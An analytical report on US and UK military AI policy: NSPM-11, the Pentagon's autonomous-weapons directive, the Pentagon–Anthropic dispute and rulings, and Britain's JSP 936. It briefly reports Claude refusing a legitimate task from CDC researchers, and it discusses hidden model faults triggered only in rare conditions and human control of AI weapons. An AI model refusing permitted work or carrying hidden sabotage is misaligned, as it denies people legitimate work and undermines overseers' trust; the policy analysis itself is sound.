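*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It has four pillars. "Adoption" means putting the most advanced models into use without delay, and "adaptation" means adjusting commercial or open-source AI to military and intelligence work. "Assurance" requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate within the law. It also requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can switch off or alter a system that troops depend on. "Accountability" keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for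 respecting civil liberties and the law, and bars the use of AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

The four technical terms in the assurance pillar have definitions. Suppose a program controls 200 small attack drones, identifies enemy vehicles from the drones' cameras and other sensors, and assigns a drone to each. Testers might apply the definitions to it like this:

| Term | Definition in the memorandum, in substance | A possible test of the drone program |
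|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | In clear weather, how many of 1,000 assignments send a drone to a real enemy vehicle? |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions | How far does that number fall in smoke, or after a fifth of the sensors fail? |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives | If an operator removes lorries from the target list, does it stop assigning drones to them? |
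| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it as needed | How soon does an operator notice a wrong assignment, and can the drone still turn back? |

The definition of robustness is stricter than the Pentagon's older principle of reliability, which covers performance only within a system's defined uses. Under the robustness definition, a tester could reasonably ask what the drone program does when refugees on tractors enter the area, even if nobody planned to use the program near civilians.

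Controllability is weaker than it appears because the White House definition has no time limit. If an operator learned from video after an attack that the program had confused buses with troop carriers, and engineers fixed the fault the next day, people would have monitored the outcome and taken corrective action. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is stricter because the operator must be able to stop the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Steerability does not depend on whether the objectives are good, so a program that faithfully attacked everything on a badly drawn target list would be highly steerable.

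The published text of the memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "human judgment", the central standard of the 2023 directive. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. The memorandum relies on the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals. That definition would make it hard to argue that a program can hold command authority, but it doesn't specify how much any of those individuals must decide.

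Trump attached deadlines to most of his orders. The updated directive was due by 3 September, together with a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a plan for giving agencies more computing power. The plan is supposed to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The range could be valuable for the drone program, which testers can't evaluate properly with a handful of drones.

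Standard methods for testing AI were due 30 days later, on 3 October. Trump gave this task to the director of national intelligence and to the defense secretary, who must work through the head of the National Security Agency, the electronic spying and code-making agency. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director were to review the methods before any publication. The order doesn't mention the Pentagon's operational testing office, which has far more experience of testing whether weapons hit their intended targets. The methods may therefore concentrate on security, such as whether an enemy can steal or corrupt a model. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

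The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* summarises Biden's aims as safe AI development, stronger national security and international governance of AI. An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, including removing people from decisions on using nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for others. Trump also rescinded the "associated guidance", which presumably includes this framework. The policy on national security systems that was due in September might restore some of the framework's rules.

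The White House called Biden's memorandum outdated and said it imposed "ideological mandates" and led to dependence on single suppliers. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the replacement "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That description is fair, though the assurance pillar would impose real demands if someone turned its four definitions into minimum scores.

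### The overdue directive

No revised version of Directive 3000.09 had become public by early December, three months after the deadline, and Vincent's 2 December report on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't mention one. The latest published text is still the one the Department of Defense issued in January 2023.

The Pentagon may be late. Both earlier versions were public, but it could have approved a new one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. In that case, the defence committees of Congress should already have received the notice the law requires.

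In June an official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Pentagon can make that a rule in the revision.

A short edit could also loosen the directive. If the Pentagon extended the exemption for supervised defensive weapons to attacks, it could field the kind of weapon the targeting doctrine describes, where AI starts the action and a person watches, without seeking approval from the three senior officials. The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" could stay unchanged. Anyone reading the new text should therefore look at the exemptions before the general principles.

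Trump also ordered an annual review of the directive. Until now the Pentagon has replaced it only once, after more than ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated six months later. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, said the revision was written to adapt to new technology. Both could be right if the annual review mainly updates examples and test methods. Annual changes to the definitions would be more disruptive, because a weapon that takes five years to develop could change category before it is finished.

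Congress could write some of the rules into law, which would stop the Pentagon from changing them on its own. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would do this for the existing review process and add criteria for testing. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register might be as useful as the ban, since it would give officials data on how often AI-enabled weapons go wrong. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. In the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

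### Two proposals and one drone program

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the revised directive to cover the software that commands weapons. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere. They argue that the directive already classifies weapons by who chooses the target, so it shouldn't matter which machine makes the choice.

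The program with 200 drones supports their argument. Suppose an officer draws a box on a map, ten kilometres by five, and orders attacks on any armoured vehicle inside it for two hours. The program picks the vehicles and sends each drone to a set of coordinates, where the drone hits what it finds. No drone has selected a target, so it is hard to call any of them autonomous. They aren't semi-autonomous either, because the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon must be selected by an operator, who must be a person. The program selected the targets, but the Pentagon could treat it as software outside the directive because it isn't a weapon.

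A Pentagon lawyer could close this gap under the current text by treating the program and the drones as one weapon system. This fits military usage, in which a weapon system normally includes the equipment a weapon needs to work. But the program's developers could answer that the drones don't need the program, because troops can also launch them by hand. Under the CSIS definition, the program itself would be an autonomous weapon and would need senior review regardless.

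CSIS doesn't discuss the repeated reviews that the proposal could require. It reports that Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and connects them through shared software called Delta. If each new type substantially changed what a similar American program could attack, the program's managers might have to return to the three senior officials each time. The officials could avoid much of this by approving the program for a class of drones and keeping automatic target selection off for any new type until testers had checked it.

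Bondar and Mande also claim more broadly that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction. That would include Maven, but perhaps also a program that sends shells to an artillery battery. Their formal definition is better because it depends on whether a system selects and engages targets.

Tan, who described the scattered tanks in Just Security, would keep the existing categories but make them more precise. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, partly because it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful strike on another vehicle. Suppose the officer orders the program to attack a column of 40 tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. One possible rule would allow the program to attack only the vehicles its sensors have tracked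 continuously since the officer chose them. If it had tracked 25 tanks, it could attack those, but attacking the other 15 would require a new human decision. Testers could measure how often the program confused a tracked tank with another one.

The CSIS definition wouldn't settle that case, because extending the directive to software doesn't define what counts as the same group of targets. Tan's approach helps less with the case of the officer's box on the map. Tan recognises that autonomy may lie in a network of connected systems rather than in a single weapon, and asks the Pentagon to assign AI agents to categories, but doesn't propose which categories. The Pentagon could adopt both proposals.

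Neither would help much if the program showed the officer 40 pairs of drones and vehicles every minute and the officer approved them all with one tap. A person would have selected every target, at 1.5 seconds each, so the drones would count as semi-autonomous. Changing the definitions won't fix this unless they also specify what a real selection involves. The Washington Examiner's September opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* argued for building human control into the systems instead of relying on definitions, which seems most persuasive in this case. The designers could let the officer approve no more than five targets at a time, and only after opening the image of each.

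### Does caution cost an advantage?

Hegseth said in January that "speed wins; speed dominates," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strongest support for this view comes from Ukraine, where CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A small attack drone can need three to six people to pilot it, watch its sensors, prepare its payload and decide on the attack. Software that does some of this work lets the same force launch more drones. Machines can also keep people out of danger. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. Bondar and Mande conclude that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates.

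The usual reply is that commanders won't use weapons they can't trust, so reliability is itself a military advantage. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the revision because he trusted the military to put reliability first. When the military doesn't, it can lose the use of a weapon. The Air Force's 2003 order that Patriot batteries not fire without permission left them largely out of action.

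But the Patriot's errors were too rare for its crews to learn to distrust it before it killed people. Commanders' distrust is therefore a reasonable safeguard against weapons that fail often and visibly, but a poor substitute for testing when failures are rare or the victims are far away.

The evidence that Russia has gained an advantage from full autonomy is weak. CSIS says in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security describes the V2U as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. Neither source gives a hit rate or error rate for the V2U. The 80% figure shows how much drones matter, but most drones still depend on a link to a human operator.

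Jamming is the best military reason to let a drone choose its own target, and an invented example shows how much of the benefit a cautious state would lose. Suppose 100 drones attack and jamming cuts the radio link to 60. The 40 still connected hit their targets 70% of the time, for 28 hits. A cautious state lets the jammed drones attack only targets that an operator had already chosen. If 30 of them have such a target and half of those reach it, the total rises to 43. If all 60 can instead search for targets alone and half of them hit something, the total is 58, although some of the extra hits will be on the wrong objects.

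The Pentagon's senior review affects only the last step, from 43 hits to 58, because a drone that continues to a target chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous and exempt. These 15 extra hits are a real advantage, and the gain would be larger if jamming usually started before operators had found any targets. But comparing a fully autonomous drone with one that can't function without its radio exaggerates how much the rules reduce effectiveness.

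The directive did not cause the delays that Bondar and Mande describe, either. They blame grand plans imposed from above and armed services that each build their own version of the same network. Delta, by contrast, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers, and it grew as units asked for new functions. Bondar and Mande recommend experimenting with autonomy now, in training and exercises. The 2023 directive already permits much of this, because research before formal development needs no senior approval and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests and exercises.

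Funding has not been the obstacle recently either. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, about 240 times as much.

A state would lose an advantage through caution if a review delayed a useful weapon and a rival meanwhile fielded a similar one that worked. Public evidence doesn't show that this has happened with any American weapon. The annual reports to Congress must include the dates on which officials approved autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon added the date of each request and the faults that reviewers found, the committees could see how long reviews take and what problems they find. A three-month review would take up 5% of a five-year development, so critics would do better to look for time savings elsewhere in the process.

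## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

A supplier can also limit how the Pentagon uses its AI by writing restrictions into the contract. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to drop two such restrictions, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to exclude a company from its systems, and Anthropic sued in two courts. One court ruled for Anthropic and the other for the Pentagon.

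### From contract terms to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations, drawing on emails and sworn statements from both sides. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usual terms for military users, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two remaining limits were purely contractual. Once Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see what users ask it and has no technical means of enforcing its terms.

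In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

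Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since designating Anthropic a danger to national security implies that the government should avoid a product the Act would be used to obtain as essential.

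Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government's lawyers later conceded that this ban had no statutory basis.

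Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." No agreement followed, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two similar laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the laws' definitions of a supply-chain risk, which proved very important.

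| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
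| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures while the case continued | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation was unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against protected speech | The speech did not cause the exclusion |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | A chance to contest the decision afterwards was enough |

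In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the first law covers covert acts by hostile parties, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The government relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave sworn evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, that the model doesn't change by itself, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test any replacement before it is used. The government offered no evidence against this. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that they couldn't trust the company.

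Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped a required step, because his notices to Congress didn't discuss less intrusive measures. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim but rejected its argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

The appeals court had been more deferential from the start. In April, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The company's motive didn't matter under the second law.

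Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that two incidents supported the majority's view that Claude might fail when troops needed it. Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had reportedly objected that a planned operation would breach its terms. Lin had read the same events differently. The researchers were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. One executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The first incident shows that a model can refuse a legitimate task, but neither incident is good evidence that Anthropic would secretly train a military version to do so.

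Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as saying that the ruling makes a contractor choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat". The majority's reading is broad, and the National Law Review points out that it might cover any software company able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

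The two rulings on the definitions are compatible, since the laws use different words, but the rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas and Lin both relied on timing. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin reasoned that Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei criticised the government in public.

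The timing doesn't show which view is right, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement. The ultimatum is better evidence, and it supports Katsas's view, because Hegseth made the threat conditional on the contract term. Lin's view is stronger on the wider measures, because a disagreement over military uses doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why a defence contractor couldn't buy it for unrelated work. Michael's memo also supports her view, since it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown. The disagreement is partly due to the two courts having different measures before them, as the appeals court was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the second law.

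### Where the case stands

The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, while the California ruling rejects the wider ban. The National Law Review notes that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract", and that it is unclear whether this covers, for example, a contractor's accounting software. Some contractors may decide it's simpler to drop Claude altogether, which would reduce the practical difference between the two bans.

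On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case, noting that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case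 Next?*, 2026).

The government has kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. In April the company gave government partners access to Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it, and thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

### The supplier clauses of Memorandum 11

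Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security turned the Pentagon's position into general policy for its suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The grammar leaves unclear whether the exception for government approval covers all of these actions or only modification. The White House fact sheet applies it to disabling and degrading as well.

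The second clause requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can do so for default, when the supplier has broken its obligations, or for convenience, which doesn't require a breach. The clause also covers subcontractors. An agency may grant a waiver of up to one year, for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, and must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

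On the evidence in the California case, Claude already met the first requirement, because Anthropic couldn't disable or change a deployed model. The memorandum doesn't mention "any lawful use" or prohibit contractual limits on use. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the termination clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Agencies could apply the clause to such companies by treating a contractual ban as a way to "prevent use". The memorandum doesn't define a pattern of conduct, so a company can't tell how many refusals would count as one.

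The ban on disabling systems is easy to defend in combat, where a headquarters that loses its software during an attack may lose track of its own troops. But the ban could also delay a safety measure. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own. If a developer discovers that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers after a change in camera settings, it can warn the Pentagon, but the memorandum sets no deadline for a reply. A contract could leave the decision with the Pentagon but require the developer to report such a fault within a day, and a named officer to restrict the system or record a reason for continuing to use it.

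### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In its published account of the agreement, OpenAI said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also said it would keep control of its safety software and that its models would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans.

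The clause on weapons forbids less than it appears to, because the current directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. If a new directive required less human control, the contract might permit more. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business his company lost. OpenAI's control of its safety software might give it more practical power to block a request than Anthropic had, depending on how OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to use it.

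The eight companies whose AI the Pentagon cleared for classified networks in May presumably accepted some version of the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth's strategy required it. But employees of two of the companies, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's main argument is that decisions about weapons should be democratically accountable. Voters choose the president, Congress funds the forces and can investigate them, and commanders answer for their orders under military law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers to none of these people for a decision about a weapon. Even someone who agrees with both of Anthropic's limits might not want the next supplier's chief executive to decide which wars its software may support.

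The second argument is that a supplier's veto is dangerous in combat. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had proposed, at a meeting on 4 December, that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception. The objection is that nobody would have time for that call if missiles were 90 seconds away. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

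Anthropic can reply that it claimed a veto only over its own product, not over operations. The Pentagon could use another model for missile defence, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. This is a good answer, though it is weaker where no substitute exists, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude, so it evidently couldn't switch immediately. Having several suppliers for each important task would reduce the danger without requiring every company to accept every use, and the memorandum tells agencies to buy from several.

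Anthropic's case starts with its knowledge of its own model, which it has watched fail in many settings. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon knows more about the weapon, the enemy and the battlefield, so neither side can judge alone how the model would perform in combat. But a developer's warning that its product isn't ready deserves some weight, particularly when the developer loses a large customer by giving it.

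The company also argues that "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard because the executive branch can change much of what that phrase permits. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, for example, and no American statute bans such weapons. Changing a contract term, by contrast, requires both parties to agree.

That is an advantage, but a contract has weaknesses. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it would probably learn of a breach only from a leak. Its executives can also change their minds, and they gave up most of the company's restrictions during these negotiations. A law passed by Congress would be a stronger safeguard than the one either side prefers. It would apply to every supplier, and it would answer the Pentagon's objection about democracy because elected officials would have written it.

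### Reliability and permission

Both sides mixed the question of whether Claude is reliable enough for a particular use with the question of who may forbid that use.

Suppose the Pentagon wants Claude to choose targets for attack drones without supervision, and decides that Claude may choose wrongly in no more than one of every 1,000 attacks. Testers could check this with about 3,000 realistic trials. If Claude failed, the Pentagon would have good reason not to field it, even if the contract allowed it. If Claude passed, Anthropic's reliability objection would be much weaker for that version and use. But the tests couldn't show whether one wrong target in 1,000 is acceptable, whether a machine should make the choice at all, or whether a company may withhold its product because it objects to that use.

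The limit on surveillance is mostly about what the government should be allowed to do with Claude. The more accurately Claude could combine location records, purchases and messages into a profile of every American, the stronger Anthropic's main objection would be, because the company feared what a government could do with such a tool. Tests could check only a smaller part of the company's argument, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

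The Pentagon also confused the questions. In his memo, Michael started from a disagreement about permission and concluded that the software might be sabotaged. That is a technical claim the Pentagon could investigate. It was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended changes, but the government didn't tell Lin's court that the audit had found any. An audit might miss a hidden fault designed to appear only in rare conditions, but that is true of any supplier's model.

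A contract could separate the two. It might bar Claude from autonomous weapons until a named version passed tests that both sides had agreed on in advance. Anthropic could examine the results, and the Pentagon could then decide whether to use that version. The Pentagon would first need a test procedure for generative AI, and Anthropic would have to accept losing its say over weapons once a version passed. The surveillance limit would need a different solution, because testing could not resolve it.

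The two courts agree more than their rulings suggest about who may decide which uses are allowed. Congress can forbid a use by law and the president can forbid it by policy, while a supplier can only decline to sell. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and neither court suggested that Anthropic could force it to accept the limits. The judges disagree about how heavily the government may penalise a company for refusing.

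## The British rules for dependable military AI

Britain regulates military AI mainly by the risk of each project, while the Pentagon's senior review depends on a weapon's category. The same British rules cover a drone that attacks radars, a program that recommends targets and a language model that handles personnel questions. The Ministry of Defence set out the underlying policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) and the detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. A JSP, or joint service publication, is a standing rulebook for the ministry and the armed forces, whereas the Pentagon's AI principles still rest on memos.

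### Context-appropriate human involvement

The Ministry of Defence allows AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time, or might only set its operating limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic weapons faster than a human could react. Officials decide case by case what kind of control is appropriate.

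This is close to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". JSP 936 also uses the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", but treats context-appropriate involvement as the way to achieve it.

Britain also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. This covers fewer weapons than it seems to, because the government defines them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Suppose a commander sends the radar-hunting munition to search twenty square kilometres for two hours, with nobody watching. The munition is autonomous under the American definition, but British officials could decide that the commander's limits were enough human involvement for it not to count as fully autonomous.

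*Killing By Code*, a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the British wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The criticism is fair if the phrase is read alone. JSP 936 makes it somewhat firmer by requiring each project to state, for every agreed use of the system, where people exercise control and who is accountable. An inspector could check that statement, but the public usually can't see it.

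The 2022 policy also contains five ethical principles for all military AI:

- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: named people remain accountable for the outcomes, with clearly defined means of control.
- Understanding: the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role.
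- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge work to reduce unintended bias and harm.
- Reliability: the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The Pentagon's "governable" principle requires an off switch, but none of the British principles expressly does. The Ministry of Defence consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months and convened an ethics panel. One of the ministry's senior civil servants chaired the panel, and its members included other officials, a serving general and outsiders such as Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. The panel only advises, and it had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

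### Parliament's call for caution

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, the committee's main demand was proper democratic oversight of how Britain develops and uses AI-powered weapons. The committee also asked the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons.

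In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the UK Government said that caution was already embedded throughout its approach, and it declined to adopt a definition. It emphasised its work with allies on norms and standards for military AI.

Britain has some reason not to define autonomous weapons. American lawyers can argue about whether a scattered group of tanks is still one target group, and a weapon that falls just outside the American definition does not need senior review. Britain's approach leaves less room for such arguments. But with a definition, Parliament would know which weapons to count. Without one, a minister can truthfully say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons while its forces use missiles that find their own targets.

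JSP 936 appeared eleven months after the committee's report and did little to meet the committee's demand for oversight. Senior leaders must keep evidence of their decisions on ethical risk, which is meant to reassure ministers "and thereby" Parliament. JSP 936 does not require the ministry to tell Parliament which AI-enabled weapons it has approved. The US Congress does receive an annual list of the autonomous weapons that passed senior review, though much of it may be classified.

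### Who answers for a project, and who approves it

Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects have proper checks. The organisation's executive board must also send a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. When developers hand a system over to its operators, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. That should make it less likely that officials don't know whether anyone will monitor their project, as happened with three projects in the Pentagon audit.

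Project teams assess ethical risk at the outset, and again whenever a material change may alter it. They combine the impact and likelihood of harm into one rating, which determines who must approve the project:

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers "by exception" |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example by the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
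| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

The Ministry of Defence doesn't explain what makes a case exceptional enough to go to a minister. It gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, and to novel or contentious uses. These go to the ministry's AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". This could mean that every AI-enabled weapon goes to the unit, or only those with a high ethical risk rating.

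The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the munition alone would choose a wrong target in 1 of every 20 attacks, and the team assumes that operators will stop nine out of ten of those mistakes. The residual rate is then 1 in 200. If operators stop only half, it is 1 in 40, five times as high. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not stop either of their systems' mistakes. An optimistic assumption about operators therefore lowers the rating, and a project with a lower rating goes to less senior people, who may be less inclined to question the assumption.

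It still makes sense to measure residual risk, because almost any weapon would look critical if its safeguards were ignored, and would need approval from the most senior officials. The ministry could reduce the problem by giving teams credit only for safeguards they have already tested with ordinary operators.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the ratings are because the toolkit for assessing ethical risk is in the second part of JSP 936, which isn't public. The published part isn't entirely consistent, since it requires the owners of "medium or high risk" projects to inform their senior officer, but neither "medium" nor "high" is one of the five ratings.

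### The radar-hunting munition in Britain

Suppose the British Army wants to develop the munition. The team must seek legal advice at the start, in addition to the weapons review that Britain must carry out as a party to Additional Protocol I. It must identify everyone the munition could affect, including its operators, nearby civilians and the enemy's radar crews. It must also analyse the hazards the AI introduces, and state who controls the munition and how. In this case, a commander sets the area and the two-hour limit, and perhaps an operator can call off an attack.

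If the team rates the risk as severe without these limits and major with them, the munition goes to the defence-wide committees instead of the second permanent secretary. If the team's rating is moderate, the Army can approve the munition itself, unless the rule on kinetic effects requires higher-level approval.

The team next defines the conditions in which the munition is supposed to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. These might be open country, dry weather and one type of radar. As under the Pentagon's manual, a separate team checks the recognition program on data kept apart from the developers' own. The tests must show that the AI works throughout these conditions, including at their edges, and that it behaves safely when it meets something outside them. The second requirement is valuable because sixty clean flights over a desert would not show how the munition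 behaves over a town. A munition approved for open country would need a safe response to a town, such as breaking off its search.

Like the American directive, JSP 936 sets no maximum error rate. Each project must define its own performance targets and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

Once the munition is in service, the Army must monitor its performance and check that the operating environment still matches the approved conditions. If nobody is in contact with the munition after launch, people can check the environment only before launch, and the munition's software must check it afterward. If the munition behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Army must withdraw it from use until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

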